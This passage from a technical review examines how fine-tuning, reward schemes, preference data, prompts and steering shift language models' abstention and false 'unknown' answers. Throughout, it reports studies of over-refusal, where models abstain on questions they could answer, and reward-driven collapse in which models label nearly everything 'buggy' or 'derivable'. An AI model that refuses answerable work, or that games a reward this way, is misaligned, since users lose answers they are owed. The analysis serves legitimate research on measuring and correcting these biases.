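| Kang and colleagues, abstentions penalised | 2 | −3 | −3 | never pays |
| Kang and colleagues, abstentions free | 2 | 0 | −3 | 60% |
| Jha and colleagues | 1 | −0.5 to 0.3 | −1 | 25% to 65% |

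On unfamiliar questions, Kang and colleagues' models increasingly guessed when training penalized abstentions as much as errors, and increasingly abstained when it did not penalize abstentions.

Jha and colleagues trained two small models on medical exam questions with an added "I don't know" option. Every question had a correct answer. Before this training, and without the option, Granite-3.3-2B answered 46.8% of the questions correctly and Qwen-3-4B answered 67.5%.

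| Reward for "I don't know" | Threshold | Granite abstained | Qwen abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

The test had only about 100 questions, so each rate could be off by up to 10 points. Even so, Granite's abstention rate clearly jumps between thresholds of 37.5% and 50%, where the threshold passes the model's average accuracy. A model that could barely tell the questions it knew from the others would abstain on almost none of them below that point and almost all of them above it. At a reward of 0, the share of questions Granite answered correctly fell to 15%.

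Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found a similar collapse on school mathematics. Their model started out right on 70% of the problems it answered. When the penalty for a wrong answer was about 3 points and "I don't know" had no penalty, the model kept answering. When the penalty for a wrong answer was about 9 points, it ended up answering at most a fifth of the problems in both runs.

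#### How a reward spreads to other items

Rewarding a model for giving an answer when it is right can also make the model give that answer when it is wrong. Bottman and Oblomkov trained two models to say whether a program was correct or buggy. The models received the reward for "buggy" only if they supplied an input on which the program failed. When the expected reward for this was three times the reward for "correct", the models called only 45% and 52% of the correct programs correct, down from 80% and 74%. In a run with only buggy programs, one model's share fell from 80% to 0% in 30 steps.

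"Buggy" is a definite verdict, so this is an analogy for hedging. But training with many undetermined items, or with a high reward for recognising them, could increase false hedges in the same way. The habit doesn't always spread, though. In the same paper's logic puzzles, the model had to say whether a goal could be derived from some rules, and it still recognised at least 97.5% of the derivable goals under every reward of this kind.

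The logic puzzles also suggest that rewards mostly move the criterion. Under some rewards, the models learned to call nearly every goal derivable. A simple classifier fitted to a model's internal states before training still separated derivable from underivable goals well afterwards, but most underivable goals had moved past its original cut-off.

#### When all the attempts fail

Many of these experiments use GRPO, an algorithm that has the model answer each question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, a binary reward gives them all the same score, and the model learns nothing. Under a ternary reward, every abstention in that group scores above average. *KARL* (2026) reports that groups of this kind dominate what a model learns about abstaining. GRPO then reinforces abstention because the model's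 other attempts failed, even if the question has an answer. Rewards can therefore create the same confusion between difficulty and missing information that Ling and colleagues suspect in the supervised examples.

A reward can also fail to remove a habit that supervised examples have taught. In another experiment, Jha and colleagues trained Granite to say "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong, and then applied reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining. The model abstained on 44% of the problems and was right on 21%, which works out at an average reward of about −0.35. A version without the supervised step answered every problem and was right on 66%, for an average of +0.32. The first model would have earned more reward by answering far more often, but it had not learned to do so after 500 steps of training.

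### What preference data reward

Preference data appear to penalize expressions of uncertainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested a reward model, trained to predict which responses people prefer, on three kinds of phrasing. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, those with a phrase such as "I'm certain" scored 0.82, and those with a phrase such as "I think" scored −1.86. Models trained on human feedback used more expressions of certainty than of doubt, while base and instruction-tuned models did the reverse. The human raters marked down expressions of doubt but showed no preference for expressions of certainty, which were slightly more common in the responses they rejected (2.95%) than in those they chose (2.72%).

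If this carried over to reasoning tests, preference training would reduce false hedges. But raters may judge "it cannot be determined" differently from "I think it's true", because the first is a definite claim about the premises and the second is a tentative answer. In Tülu 3, preference training raised the hit rate on unanswerable questions by 10 points. The evidence that preference data cause false hedges is therefore weak, though a dataset whose preferred responses were unusually cautious could still cause them.

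Reward models can also learn a default score for unfamiliar answers. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge factual answers, and found that the models gave unfamiliar answers high scores when all the unfamiliar training examples were correct, and low scores when they were all wrong. By the same logic, a reward model that had mostly seen "cannot be determined" preferred on hard questions could reward it on any hard question.

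### An experiment to tell the causes apart

The causes make different predictions for copies of one base model trained on generated logic items, where the program that builds each item knows its correct label and the length of its proof. The experiment would have three parts:

1. **Vary the proportions.** Keep every label correct, and make 20%, 40% or 60% of the hard items undetermined. If models learn label proportions, false hedges on new hard items should rise with that share, and rise abruptly when the model always gives its likeliest answer.
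2. **Vary the reason.** Keep the share of "unknown" labels among the hard items at 40%, but put some of them on determinate items that an older model failed to solve. The label-proportion account predicts no change on items the model can't tell apart. The mismatch account predicts more false hedges on items it could have solved, and fewer if the older model's failures carry a separate label such as "I couldn't work this out".
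3. **Vary the reward.** Train one of the supervised copies further, with different rewards for a wrong "unknown". Any change in false hedges at this stage comes from the rewards, because the supervised examples are the same.

Each copy also needs a test on undetermined items, so that its hit rate can be compared as well.

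## Fine-tuning and other changes that strengthen or correct the bias

Developers sometimes train a model to abstain so that it stops inventing answers. The usual method also makes the model abstain on questions it used to answer correctly. Some proposed corrections have the same side effect, because they make a model more likely to abstain without making it much better at judging when it should.

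### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

*Refusal-aware tuning* has three steps:

1. Put a large set of questions with known answers to the model.
2. Keep the correct answer as the training target for every question the model gets right. For every question it gets wrong, replace the target with "I don't know".
3. Train the model on the result.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, call this side effect *over-refusal*. They cite an earlier experiment in which this training cut accuracy on TriviaQA from 45.1% to 28.6%, and they propose CRaFT as a remedy. Their own results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct are below, with abstentions calculated as the remainder.

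| Training | MMLU: right | Wrong | Abstained | TriviaQA: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 33.1% | 0.1% | 66.8% | 33.2% | 0% |
| On unchanged answers | 69.5% | 30.5% | 0% | 55.0% | 38.1% | 6.9% |
| Refusal-aware | 63.9% | 21.6% | 14.5% | 45.4% | 13.2% | 41.4% |
| CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 37.1% | 43.5% | 10.9% | 45.6% |

Refusal-aware tuning lowered the share of wrong answers on MMLU by 11.5 points and the share of right answers by only 2.9. On TriviaQA, wrong answers fell by 20 points, but right answers fell by 21.4. Over-refusal doesn't explain all of that drop in right answers, because training on unchanged answers also lowered them by 11.8 points.

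When a model can't answer a trivia question, "I don't know" is at least true. The same recipe would do more damage on logic items, because it would label a determinate item "cannot be determined" whenever the model failed to find the proof. Ling and colleagues suspect that ordinary instruction data contains this kind of mislabelling.

Training on trivia can also affect how a model handles questions that come with all the information needed to answer them. In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained on TriviaQA, then tested on questions whose accompanying passage contained the correct answer. Every abstention is therefore a false hedge, and the false-hedge rate is 100% minus the percentages of right and wrong answers.

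| Method | Right | Wrong | False-hedge rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning, ordinary prompt | 71.2% | 28.8% | 0% |
| No tuning, prompt to abstain if uncertain | 58.1% | 17.9% | 24.0% |
| Refusal-aware tuning | 61.0% | 11.8% | 27.2% |
| Denoised tuning, two versions | 51.5% and 55.8% | 9.2% | 39.3% and 35.0% |

An and colleagues instead count an abstention on this test as correct if the untuned model got the question wrong, even though the passage contained the answer. That is a sensible way to measure whether a model abstains when it would otherwise be wrong, but it leaves out the loss to a user who supplied the right document and got no answer. The prompt alone produced nearly as many false hedges as refusal-aware tuning did, so such tuning isn't their only cause.

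### Conflicting labels

Zhu and colleagues attribute over-refusal to two conflicts in the training data. One, the *static conflict*, arises when the model represents two questions almost identically but happens to get one right and the other wrong. The first question keeps its answer in the training data, while the second is labeled "I don't know". A model that can't tell the questions apart will learn to abstain on both some of the time, as the label-proportion account predicts.

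A *dynamic conflict* arises because the labels describe the model as it was before training. Training may teach the model to answer a question whose target is still "I don't know". Zhu and colleagues tested this by briefly training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions that it already answered well. The probability it gave the correct answer rose on 69% of the MMLU questions where that probability had been below 50%. The 69% includes questions where the rise was small and the answer stayed wrong.

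On TriviaQA, the same check found a rise for only 12% to 23% of such questions, depending on how many examples the trial training used. Some of the difference comes from measurement, because accuracy on these questions could change only in steps of a tenth. Still, refusal-aware tuning lost the most correct answers on TriviaQA, so dynamic conflict is probably not the main cause there.

#### Dropping the conflicting examples

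CRaFT drops the questions that the model got wrong but improved on during trial training. It relabels the remaining wrong answers where the model was least certain as "I don't know", and keeps the correct answers where the model was most certain. "I don't know" made up four fifths of the training targets under both CRaFT and ordinary refusal-aware tuning, which helps explain why both led to so much abstention.

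CRaFT did not preserve more right answers. In seven of eight comparisons, covering two models and four tests, it gave fewer than ordinary refusal-aware tuning did. Zhu and colleagues count it as an improvement because of their combined score, which simplifies to

> score = right − wrong × (right before tuning / wrong before tuning)

A model that abstains at random scores zero. On MMLU, where each wrong answer cancels about two right ones, CRaFT scores 34.0 and refusal-aware tuning scores 20.4. If each wrong answer cancelled only one right answer, the scores would be nearly equal, at 43.7 and 42.3.

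The MMLU results also give a rough estimate of sensitivity (d') and criterion, if we assume that tuning left the model's knowledge unchanged, so that each lost answer became an abstention. After refusal-aware tuning, the model abstained on 35% of the questions it would have got wrong and 4% of those it would have got right, which gives a d' of 1.32 and a criterion of +1.05. CRaFT raised those rates to 71% and 20%, which gives a d' of 1.39 and a criterion of +0.14. Nearly all of the change came from the model abstaining more readily.

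#### Dropping the borderline examples

The denoised tuning in the table of reading questions chooses examples in another way. An and colleagues first trained a linear classifier to predict, from the model's internal state, whether the model would answer a question correctly. They kept only the quarter of the training questions farthest from the classifier's boundary. Of these, they left the answers unchanged for questions the model was predicted to get right and replaced the other answers with "I don't know".

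On TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B scored 77.6 out of 100 after training on the quarter of examples farthest from the classifier's boundary, 74.6 after training on a middle quarter and 73.2 after training on the nearest. The score measures how well the model answers questions it knew before tuning and abstains on the others. Although the classifier did little better than chance close to the boundary, training on those examples lowered the score by only 4.4 points compared with the farthest quarter. A simpler filter, which kept only questions that the model got right in all ten attempts or wrong in all ten, led to a score of 76.2.

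These scores don't include separate hit and false-hedge rates for trivia. On the reading questions, removing the borderline examples reduced wrong answers from 11.8% to 9.2% but raised the false-hedge rate by 8 to 12 points. Clean labels for what a model knows from memory evidently don't teach it to recognize when a passage has enough information to answer a question.

An and colleagues also varied the share of "I don't know" targets in a fixed set of 20,000 examples. With fewer of these targets, the model gave more right answers and also more wrong ones. They conclude that this kind of tuning can't eliminate over-abstention and invented answers at the same time.

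### Questions that an image can't answer

The largest increases in abstention come from models that process images. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) trained three such models on 10,000 examples and tested them on 900 questions about 176 images. None of the images contained enough evidence to answer its questions, so refusing was always correct and the refusal rate is a hit rate.

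| Training | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 26.6% | 34.7% |
| Supervised | 87.7% | 90.3% | 94.9% |
| ORPO | 83.9% | 87.3% | 94.2% |
| DPO | 40.4% | 31.1% | 88.7% |
| SimPO | 20.0% | 27.7% | 38.9% |

DPO and SimPO train on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and ORPO combines this with supervised training. The high hit rates somewhat overstate the improvement because some responses both refused and attempted an answer. After supervised tuning, up to 31% of InternVL3-2B's responses did this.

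To look for false refusals, Suresh and colleagues asked every model to describe each of the 176 images. None refused. Accuracy on MMMU, a set of university-level questions about images, changed by at most about 2 points. These results show that the models don't refuse everything, but a model can describe an image by naming any visible object. A harder control would ask for a specific visible detail, such as the colour of a half-hidden car, and compare the answers with those for an image that hides the car completely. Without such questions, we can't calculate d' or tell how much of the rise from 14% to 88% is better recognition of missing evidence.

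### Supervised tuning that evens out the options

Ordinary supervised tuning can reduce a model's preference for particular options. In *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*, Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2025) tuned Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on US bar exam questions, using between 1 and 225 examples for each area of law. On 200 test questions, they measured how often each model chose each option, minus how often that option was correct. Before tuning, Llama 2 chose C too often, and Llama 3 chose C and D too often. These biases shrank with more training, and Llama 2's choices were nearly balanced at 75 to 125 examples per area.

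Accuracy also rose, from an average of 18.5% to 36.8% for Llama 2 and from 35.8% to about 52% for Llama 3. Fernandes and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learned the task and not just the proportions of the answer letters. But part of both improvements came from better formatting. Before tuning, 43% of Llama 2's responses and 30% of Llama 3's had no readable answer. Tuning on ten examples per area cut those figures to about 5% and 2%.

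The experiment's options were A to D, with none for uncertainty, so it tested a preference for letters rather than hedging. A model that overuses "unknown" might respond to balanced examples in the same way. But a preference for C is unrelated to a question's content, and a few examples can show that it's useless. When a model answers "unknown" after failing to find a proof, the answer depends on the content, so correcting it may also require better reasoning.

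### Rewriting a few influential examples

Large instruction datasets contain few examples of abstention, and developers may want to know which ones matter. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, ranked 64,000 instruction examples by an *influence function*, which estimates how a behaviour would change if one example counted slightly more in training:

> influence of example z = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

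Here *f* measures how likely the model is to give abstaining replies to 300 test questions, most of which have no known answer or a false premise. *L*(*z*) is the training loss on the example, ∇ is the direction of parameter change that increases a quantity fastest, and *H* describes the curvature of the overall loss. A positive value predicts that giving the example more weight would increase abstention.

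Luo and colleagues retrained four models after changing 1,600 examples at a time (2.5% of the data) from either end of the ranking. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, but replacing their responses with generic abstentions had a clear effect. These are the results for OLMo2-7B, with false-hedge rates estimated from the published recall, precision and accuracy.

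| Responses rewritten as abstentions | Hit rate | False-hedge rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | about 11% |
| 1,600 random examples | 50% | about 15% |
| 1,600 predicted to increase abstention most | 60% | about 21% |
| 1,600 predicted to reduce abstention most | 63% | about 25% |

The ranking was useful for choosing which examples to rewrite, since rewriting random ones had much less effect. But d' went from about 1.1 to 1.0 between the first and last rows, while the criterion fell from about 0.65 to 0.18. The rewritten examples made the model abstain more readily on both kinds of question.

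Luo and colleagues also made the opposite change, replacing responses with promises to comply, and the models abstained less. This doesn't yet fix false hedges, because a response such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request" contains no answer and so can't teach a model to find one. A more promising version would rank examples by their influence on "unknown" answers to determinate items, and replace the responses in the worst ones with correct, worked-out answers.

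### Rewards for both kinds of question

Reinforcement learning can reward correct answers and correct abstentions in the same run. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and first gave it supervised training on 4,600 worked responses, including abstentions that named the missing information. They then applied reinforcement learning with a mix of about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards were as follows:

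| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | not possible |
| Other answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the missing information correctly named | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", without it | −1 | 0.3 |

The penalty for a false hedge determines how sure the model must be before abstaining pays. Let *u* be the probability that a question is unanswerable, *p* the chance of answering correctly if it is answerable, *r* the reward for a correct abstention, and λ the penalty. Answering earns (1 − *u*)*p* on average, and abstaining earns *ur* − (1 − *u*)λ. Abstaining therefore pays when

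> u/(1 − u) > (p + λ)/r

With *p* at 0.6 and *r* at 1, the model should abstain when *u* is above 37.5% with no penalty, and above 61.5% with a penalty of 1. Liang and colleagues tried several penalties. The values of d' and c here are calculated from their rates.

| Version | Hit rate | False-hedge rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.4% | 18.8% | −0.43 | +1.10 |
| Supervised training only | 51.9% | 17.3% | 0.99 | +0.45 |
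| Both stages, no penalty | 82.4% | 36.2% | 1.28 | −0.29 |
| Both stages, penalty 0.5 | 63.9% | 22.8% | 1.10 | +0.19 |
| Both stages, penalty 1 | 68.1% | 20.4% | 1.30 | +0.18 |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 4.4% | 0.5% | 0.87 | +2.14 |

Most of the gain in sensitivity came from the supervised stage. Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 moved the criterion by almost half a unit without changing d'. It also raised the share of answerable questions answered correctly from 46.1% to 57.2%. A developer whose model hedges too much during such training should therefore check this penalty early.

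The final model is far better than the original at recognising unanswerable questions, but its false-hedge rate is slightly higher. Training without unanswerable questions almost eliminated false hedges and gave the highest accuracy on answerable questions, 67.5%, but the resulting model tried to answer nearly every unanswerable question.

The improvement carried over only partly to Abstain-QA, which was not used in training. The hit rate rose from 30.0% to 40.1% and the false-hedge rate from 15.3% to 16.8%, so d' rose from about 0.5 to 0.7. A version trained on more supervised examples instead of with reinforcement learning had a hit rate of 78.4% and a false-hedge rate of 24.1%, for a d' of 1.49. That is better than Liang and colleagues' preference for reinforcement learning would suggest, but this version answered only 47.1% of the answerable questions correctly.

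Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, also train on both answerable and unanswerable questions, with about 60% unanswerable. They noticed that reasoning models usually identify what information is missing within the first quarter of their reasoning and then carry on. Their reward penalises reasoning after the model has determined whether anything crucial is missing. Abstention performance improved by 14.7% on average, and the reasoning became 44% shorter.

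Rewarding a model for stopping early suits a word problem that lacks a number, because the gap is often visible early. But on a logic item with a nine-step proof, a missing link looks the same as one the model hasn't derived yet. If the "unknown" option causes false hedges by ending the search for a proof too soon, this reward could make them more common. A test on determinate items with long proofs would show whether it does.

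### Adjusting for a different mix of labels

A model can hedge too much simply because "unknown" was correct more often in its training than it is in use. If the developer knows both proportions and can read the model's probabilities, a correction requires no retraining. By Bayes' rule, the probability of label *y* for item *x* is proportional to how typical *x* is of items with that label, times the label's overall share π(*y*). Replacing the training share with the test share gives

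> log p'(y|x) = log p(y|x) + log π_test(y) − log π_train(y) + constant

The constant makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In this example, 60% of the training items were "unknown", but the three labels are equally common in the test.

| | True | False | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Share in training | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Share in the test | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
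| Test share ÷ training share | 1.667 | 1.667 | 0.556 |
| Probability × ratio | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.278 |
| Corrected probability | 60% | 15% | 25% |

The answer changes from "unknown" to "true". The correction divides the odds of "unknown" by 3 for every item, which raises the threshold for hedging and leaves d' unchanged. The three commercial models hedged on 34.5% of determinate logic items. The same shift would reduce that rate to about 12%, but also cut their hit rate from 85% to about 61%.

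The correction gives wrong results in several situations:

- The items within a label have changed. If the test's undetermined items are subtler than those in training, the model underestimates "unknown" on them, and the shares don't reveal this.
- The training share varies with difficulty. A model may have learned that 60% of hard items and 10% of easy ones are undetermined, so a single overall share corrects both groups by the wrong amount.
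- The probabilities are unreliable. A model that has just written "so the statement doesn't follow" will give "unknown" a probability near 100%, and dividing the odds by 3 changes nothing. Sampling several complete responses and adjusting their proportions would work better.
- A label never appeared in training. Its share is then zero, and the formula has no value.

Someone who doesn't know the training shares can get much the same result as the formula by trying several thresholds on held-out items and choosing the best one.

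### Prompts and internal steering

Prompts are the easiest control to apply, and they usually affect mainly the criterion, as Gupta and Tanwisuth found for safety refusals. Results from other tasks mostly agree.

Suresh and colleagues added an instruction to refuse if the image didn't provide enough evidence. This raised refusal by 19 to 45 points, depending on the model and on whether the instruction came before or after the question. A vaguer instruction, to refuse if the request "should not be answered", raised refusal by 18 to 41 points and had a larger effect than the first on InternVL3-2B. The models therefore refused more often even when the instruction didn't mention missing evidence.

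Moving the evidence instruction from before the question to after it also changed how often the models refused, lowering refusal by about 8 points in both InternVL models and raising it by 15 in Qwen. Across all the instructions, the move switched between 14% and 24% of items from answer to refusal or the reverse. A developer can't assume that an instruction tuned on one model will work on another.

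Prompting can be less precise than training. When Zhu and colleagues told the untuned Llama 3 to say "I don't know" if it didn't know, its MMLU results implied a d' of about 0.6, half that of the tuned versions. Worked examples can do better for a model that can't yet do the task. When Liang and colleagues put five in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen's hit rate rose from 9.4% to 59.2%, while its false-hedge rate rose only from 18.8% to 23.2%. The 32-billion-parameter version could already do the task. Its d' barely changed, from 1.37 to 1.45, but its criterion fell from 0.51 to 0.31.

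*Steering* changes a model's internal activity while it runs. Suresh and colleagues took each model's average internal state on questions it refused, subtracted its average on questions it answered, and added a multiple of the difference at each step of a new response. Refusal rose by 1 to 15 points in all 21 combinations of model and prompt. They also tested a random direction and one built from shuffled labels in two of the seven prompt conditions, and neither clearly increased refusal.

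The steered models described images as readily as before, refusing none of 704 requests. As with the tuned models, that control contained no difficult answerable questions, so the experiment can't show whether steering moved the criterion or improved recognition. Dong and colleagues tested both kinds of case when they steered tool use, and found that steering mainly moved the criterion. If the same holds here, subtracting an abstention direction would reduce false hedges but also lose some hits.

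### A before-and-after protocol

Anyone who trains, prompts or steers a model to correct its hedging can check the result as follows.

1. **Build the training items in matched sets.** Each set needs a true, a false and an undetermined version with the same subject and similar wording, like the three items about Ada. Simple pairs of one determinate and one undetermined item would make "unknown" correct half the time, twice as often as "true" or "false".
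2. **Balance difficulty as well as labels.** Use the same range of proof lengths for true and false items, and make the undetermined versions from proofs of every length. Otherwise the model can learn that hard items are usually undetermined.
3. **Keep failure separate from the verdict.** If a model fails a determinate item, leave the correct answer as the target. To teach it to report failure, give it a different response, such as "I couldn't work this out", and score that response separately.
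4. **Hold out three kinds of test.** Use new sets of the same type, determinate and undetermined items with longer proofs than any in training, and a different task, such as questions about a passage. All three need both kinds of item.
5. **Train a control copy.** Give it the same amount of ordinary training from the same starting point, without the change under test. On TriviaQA, training on unchanged answers caused more than half of the apparent over-refusal.
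6. **Run the same tests before and after.** Rotate the options, keep the prompt fixed, and publish the full confusion matrix with a separate column for unreadable responses. Report the gold and predicted shares, the hit rate, the false-hedge rate, d' and c, and the accuracy of the definite answers.
7. **Measure the uncertainty.** With 500 items of each kind and rates like those of the three commercial models, the 95% margin is about ±0.18 for d' and ±0.09 for c. Matched items aren't independent, so resample whole sets to get margins for the change.

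Suppose the false-hedge rate falls from 35% to 20%. If the hit rate also falls, from 85% to 73%, d' is still about 1.45 and only the criterion has moved, so a different threshold or prompt might have achieved the same result with less effort. If the hit rate stays at 85%, d' has risen to about 1.9, and the model has become better at recognising when the premises determine the answer.
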